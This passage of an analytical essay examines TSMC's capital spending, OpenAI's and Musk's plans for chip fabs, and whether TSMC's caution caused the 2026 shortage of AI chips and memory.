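Taiwan generates much of its electricity from imported natural gas. In April 2026, when trouble in the Middle East threatened those imports, TSMC told investors that the government had secured enough gas through at least May, about six weeks ahead. TSMC expected no near-term disruption, but building many more fabs in Taiwan would have made the industry more vulnerable to such a crisis.

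Powering the data centres would have been a much bigger problem. The 54 in the earlier example would need 270 gigawatts, 54 times the 5 gigawatts that a Japanese official laughed at. If data centres can't get power, their owners will stop buying chips and the fabs will run out of orders. An analyst raised this risk on TSMC's July 2026 call, and by October the company had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply at American data centres. Wei said the feedback was good, according to 张.

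TSMC also said in October that demand exceeded supply even after it allowed for data centres' power and customers' finances, according to a Korean report on the call, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026). TSMC had a motive to sound confident, because Asian chip shares were falling over doubts about AI spending. But it was still expanding, and it would lose a great deal if it built fabs for data centres that never opened.

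### Which limit binds in late 2026?

Memory is probably in the shortest supply. Suppliers have sold their output years ahead, and their profits suggest a severe shortage. In July 2026 Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 68%. Margins are an imperfect measure of scarcity, though, because Wei also said that TSMC avoids sudden price rises that its customers might not survive.

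Packaging and advanced wafers are also in short supply. An analyst on the April call said TSMC's customers were calling wafers their biggest constraint. In June, Wei told reporters that TSMC was "trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). By October, the company expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, according to 박.

A lack of money isn't holding TSMC back. At the end of September 2026 it had $126 billion in cash and securities, about twice its capital expenditure budget for the year. It is holding back partly by choice, because Wei still worries about building too much. But even if he had wanted to spend all that money that autumn, a fab begun then would not have reached full production before 2029.

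## What happened after 2024, and who was right?

In October 2024, within weeks of the New York Times article, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI builds first chip with Broadcom and TSMC, scales back foundry ambition* reported that OpenAI had considered raising money for a network of foundries but had dropped the plan "for now" because of the cost and time involved.

OpenAI decided instead to design a chip and pay others to make it, as Amazon and Google do. About 20 people were working on the chip, led by engineers who had worked on Google's Tensor Processing Units. They were developing it with Broadcom, which helps other companies prepare their designs for manufacture. The chip was for inference, or running models that have already been trained. OpenAI had secured capacity at TSMC through Broadcom to make it in 2026. OpenAI was therefore still pursuing the chip that Altman had wanted from Tigris,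 but without the new fabs, and it would compete with TSMC's other customers for capacity.

A year later, OpenAI and Broadcom announced that between late 2026 and the end of 2029 they would install enough of these chips to draw 10 gigawatts of electricity. By November 2026, OpenAI's chip was called Jalapeño, but Parekh still described the company as designing its own chips rather than running on them.

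### OpenAI's spending commitments

In January 2025 Altman joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Abu Dhabi's MGX and the software company Oracle. It aimed to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. That May, G42 announced a 1-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, which OpenAI and Oracle would operate. Much of the original plan was going ahead with some of the same backers, but none of these companies was paying for fabs.

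Altman soon wanted far more than Stargate. In a September 2025 blog post, he set the goal of producing a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week, or 52 a year. By Elon Musk's estimate, the world was making about 20 gigawatts of AI chips a year in early 2026. The press reported in autumn 2025 that Altman had visited TSMC again, as well as Samsung, SK Hynix and the server maker Foxconn, to ask for more production. Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent to supply Stargate with memory, with a target of up to 900,000 wafers a month. In October, Altman told the technology analyst Ben Thompson that he would like TSMC to just build more capacity.

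By then, Altman was putting OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years for about 30 gigawatts, or $47 billion per gigawatt. At that price, adding a gigawatt a week would cost $2.4 trillion a year, and three years of it would cost more than the $7 trillion that had sounded absurd in 2024.

CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was now telling investors to expect a lower total, about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The two totals cover different periods, but if the new one covers 2026 to 2030, the yearly average fell from about $175 billion to $120 billion.

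Altman also still had some interest in fabs. In November 2025, after OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the government might guarantee loans for AI infrastructure, he wrote on X that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But he said it had discussed loan guarantees for building fabs in the United States, though it had not formally applied. Such guarantees would have fixed the weakest part of his 2023 plan, which was that lenders had to rely on OpenAI's promise to buy the chips.

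### TSMC's expansion

TSMC's capital expenditure fell slightly in 2024, the first full year after Altman's visit, and then more than doubled in two years.

| Year | Capital expenditure | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $36.3 billion | |
| 2023 | $30.4 billion | −16% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | −2% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | +37% |
| 2026 (budget) | $60–64 billion | +47% to +56% |

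Because fabs take years to build, the low spending of 2023 and 2024 helped determine how many chips TSMC could make in 2026. After the shareholders' meeting that June, Wei told reporters, "Customer demand is so high, and we can only support so much," according to a Reuters report cited in The Executive Brief's *TSMC says AI demand is outrunning its new US factories*. In September, Hou said that AI demand had nearly doubled in six months and that he had seen nothing like its growth in 30 years, according to Newtalk's *台積電：AI需求成長迅猛是30年未見 全球20座廠同時推進* (2026).

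TSMC's board responded in May by approving $31.3 billion for future capacity and up to $20 billion more for the Arizona subsidiary, according to TSMC (2026). In November it approved another $40.9 billion. These amounts are permissions to spend, so they should not be added to the yearly figures in the table.

The most confusing number is TSMC's total investment in Arizona. On 4 December 2026, at a groundbreaking ceremony in Phoenix, Wei announced an additional $100 billion, and Trump said this brought the total to $365 billion. TSMC corrected him the same day. Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026) quotes the company as saying its official investment "remains US$265 billion", because Wei had already announced the $100 billion in July. A White House official still repeated the higher total.

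TSMC is almost certainly right. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026), published in July, gives the same sum: an original $65 billion, $100 billion added in March 2025, and $100 billion added that day. It announced four more facilities, for a total of 12 fabs and packaging plants. When TSMC chose the site in 2020, it planned to spend $12 billion.

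The Commerce Department presented the July investment as a result of the January trade deal between the United States and Taiwan, while Wei said it would serve "strong multi-year demand" from American customers. Both the deal and the demand probably influenced TSMC's decision. The Arizona total is therefore an imperfect measure of the demand TSMC expects, since the company might have built some of these plants later or in Taiwan without pressure from Washington.

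### TSMC invests in OpenAI

*TSMC plans investments in Anthropic, OpenAI* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's board approved investments of up to $500 million each in OpenAI and its rival Anthropic on 10 November 2026. TSMC would buy preferred shares in OpenAI and common shares in Anthropic at its IPO price. *台積電重大宣布！Q3每股配息9元 再砸最多10億美元入股OpenAI、Anthropic* (黃, 2026) noted that TSMC had not yet disclosed how much it would actually invest or how large its stakes would be.

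TSMC had previously invested mainly in chip designers, which might become customers. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the new stakes were part of a "reinforcing loop" that would build a richer and, he hoped, bigger ecosystem. 今周刊's *台積電壓線入股Anthropic和OpenAI 同步成立投資子公司* (2026) gave another purpose, to track demand in the market where the chips end up. That would be useful to TSMC, which distrusts its customers' forecasts.

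The investment is tiny for TSMC, so it is weak evidence that the company regrets reportedly dismissing Altman as a "podcasting bro". The $500 million for OpenAI is a little over 1% of the capital spending that the board approved on the same day, and about what TSMC spends on buildings and equipment in three days. 今周刊 also reported that TSMC's investment was the smallest of seven by technology companies in a private sale of Anthropic shares. TSMC now has a small financial interest in OpenAI's success, but it is still not building fabs based on OpenAI's promises.

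### Musk's Terafab

Like Altman, Musk has wanted far more fabs than the industry was building. In March 2026 Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, announced Terafab, a Texas plant that would make processors and memory and package them in one place. His long-term aim is a terawatt of AI chips a year, 50 times his estimate of world output. He said he would not have the chips he needs for his cars, robots and satellites unless he built the plant, because existing chipmakers could not expand quickly enough.

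Musk's plan differs from Altman's in that Tesla and SpaceX would both pay for the plant and buy its chips. If Musk has overestimated demand, his own companies and their shareholders would bear much of the loss. TSMC would have less reason to object to such a plan than to one that depended on a start-up's orders and outside investors' money.

Musk also needed a partner that knew how to make advanced chips. Intel joined in April, and Musk said he planned to use 14A, an Intel process that was still in development. But when SpaceX filed in May to sell shares to the public, it told investors that Terafab was in the "very early stages", that the partners had not settled the financial terms, and that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay in the project.

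The dollar figures vary as much as they did in Altman's case. County filings put the cost at $55 billion for the initial phases and up to $119 billion for the whole site. In August, SpaceX put the cost of the first phase at $16.8 billion. The tax agreement with Grimes County, where the plant will stand, requires SpaceX to invest only $5 billion by the end of 2030. Musk's reported targets are 100,000 wafers a month at first and eventually a million, which equals the output of ten of TSMC's largest fabs. Ten such fabs would cost well over $200 billion at the prices given earlier, so even $119 billion looks too low for the full plan.

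Tesla has started building a research fab in Austin, which Musk expects to cost about $3 billion and process a few thousand wafers a month. An agreement with the state gives 1 December 2026 to the end of 2028 as the construction period for the main plant. Terafab has therefore got further than Altman's fabs did, but it has not yet shown that a newcomer can make advanced chips in large numbers.

When a shareholder asked about Terafab in June 2026, Wei said his conclusion was to "bless him", according to Central News Agency's *TSMC Chairman Wei* (2026). This could be sincere or a polite way of expressing doubt, but it was milder than "too aggressive". By October he was more interested and said TSMC was evaluating whether to work with Terafab, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026). The evaluation doesn't commit TSMC to anything, but if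 TSMC ended up running fabs that Musk had paid for, the arrangement would look a lot like the one Altman proposed in 2023.

### Did TSMC's caution cause the shortage?

Thompson argued in his newsletter Stratechery in January 2026 that TSMC was slowing the AI boom by building too little. A foundry has to pay for empty fabs if it builds too many, but most of the loss from building too few falls on customers such as Nvidia, Google and Microsoft, which miss out on sales. A foundry without a strong competitor can therefore be more cautious than its customers would like. Thompson thought that those customers should help Intel and Samsung become serious alternatives.

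TSMC's record supports much of this. The company cut its capital expenditure in each of the two years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Even at the end of 2025, after three years of rapid growth in AI, it estimated its equipment needs for 2026 at little more than half of what they turned out to be by July. Wei's practice of discounting customers' forecasts protects TSMC from double-counting, but this time he seems to have discounted them too heavily.

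In TSMC's defence, it cut spending in 2023 during a slump in demand for phones and computers, when it had idle capacity and AI chips were a much smaller part of its business. It also did not cause the whole shortage, since memory, which it does not make, is at least as scarce as advanced wafers.

Altman's plan would have moved the builder's risk to the UAE and other investors, which addressed Thompson's problem two years before Thompson described it. The idea was sound, but OpenAI was the wrong company to guarantee the orders because it was losing a lot of money. Nvidia, Microsoft or the US government would have been a far more convincing guarantor.

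### Would 36 more fabs have been full?

A chip shortage in 2026 does not show that 36 extra plants would have had enough orders to run at full capacity. Even if TSMC had agreed immediately, none of the plants would have reached full production before late 2026, so they could have done little to ease the shortage so far. They would have needed customers mainly in the 2030s, and nobody yet knows how many chips AI companies will buy then.

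The plants would also have added so much capacity that a company could be badly short of chips and still not need it all. TSMC's fabs, old and new, could process about 17 million wafers in 2024. If each of Altman's 36 plants had processed 30,000 wafers a month, together they would have added 13 million a year, or about three quarters of TSMC's total. At 100,000 a month each, they would have added 43 million a year, or two and a half times that total.

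On the other hand, 36 is no longer an outlandish number of plants. 台灣大紀元's *台積電全球近20座廠建置中* (2026) reported that TSMC already had nearly 20 under way. By TSMC's own loose way of counting, it may well start 36 within a few years of Altman's visit. But TSMC chose the timing and can delay the later plants if orders fall. Altman's plants would have been in addition to these, with much of the money committed before anyone knew whether the boom would last.

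Demand still depends on a few companies that spend much more than they earn. On 3 December 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year. Chip shares fell the next morning, with Nvidia and AMD down 4% and TSMC down 3% (Moadel, 2026, *Trump Heads to TSMC's Arizona Plant Today*). Moadel thought TSMC fell less because it makes chips for every designer. Fabs built mainly to serve OpenAI would not have had that protection.

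The investors' reaction seems a little harsh. OpenAI's revenue is running at more than thirteen times the $3.7 billion it projected for 2024, according to Reuters. Almost no one at TSMC could have been expected to assume such fast growth. In late 2025, Altman predicted that OpenAI's revenue would reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. Growing from $50 billion to $200 billion in four years would require an increase of about 41% a year, much slower than its recent growth.

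OpenAI has to pay for compute before that revenue arrives. Even the lower average of $120 billion a year is more than twice what it now takes in, so investors, lenders or suppliers have to cover the difference. Nvidia provides some of that support. Parekh put its guarantees at $530 billion and called it the "lender of last resort" for companies that buy its chips. He thought this support was on pause after Jensen Huang left Nvidia in November 2026. If it does not resume, some of the orders that TSMC now has to turn away could disappear, and TSMC would benefit from not having built capacity for them.

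Altman was therefore the better forecaster of demand, at least up to 2026, but TSMC was right to refuse his plan. Its mistake was expanding so little on its own. Two extra fabs at $20 billion each, built over three years from 2024, would have raised its capital expenditure for those years by about 30%. The risk would have been real, but TSMC could have survived it, and the fabs would be starting production about when its customers most needed them.
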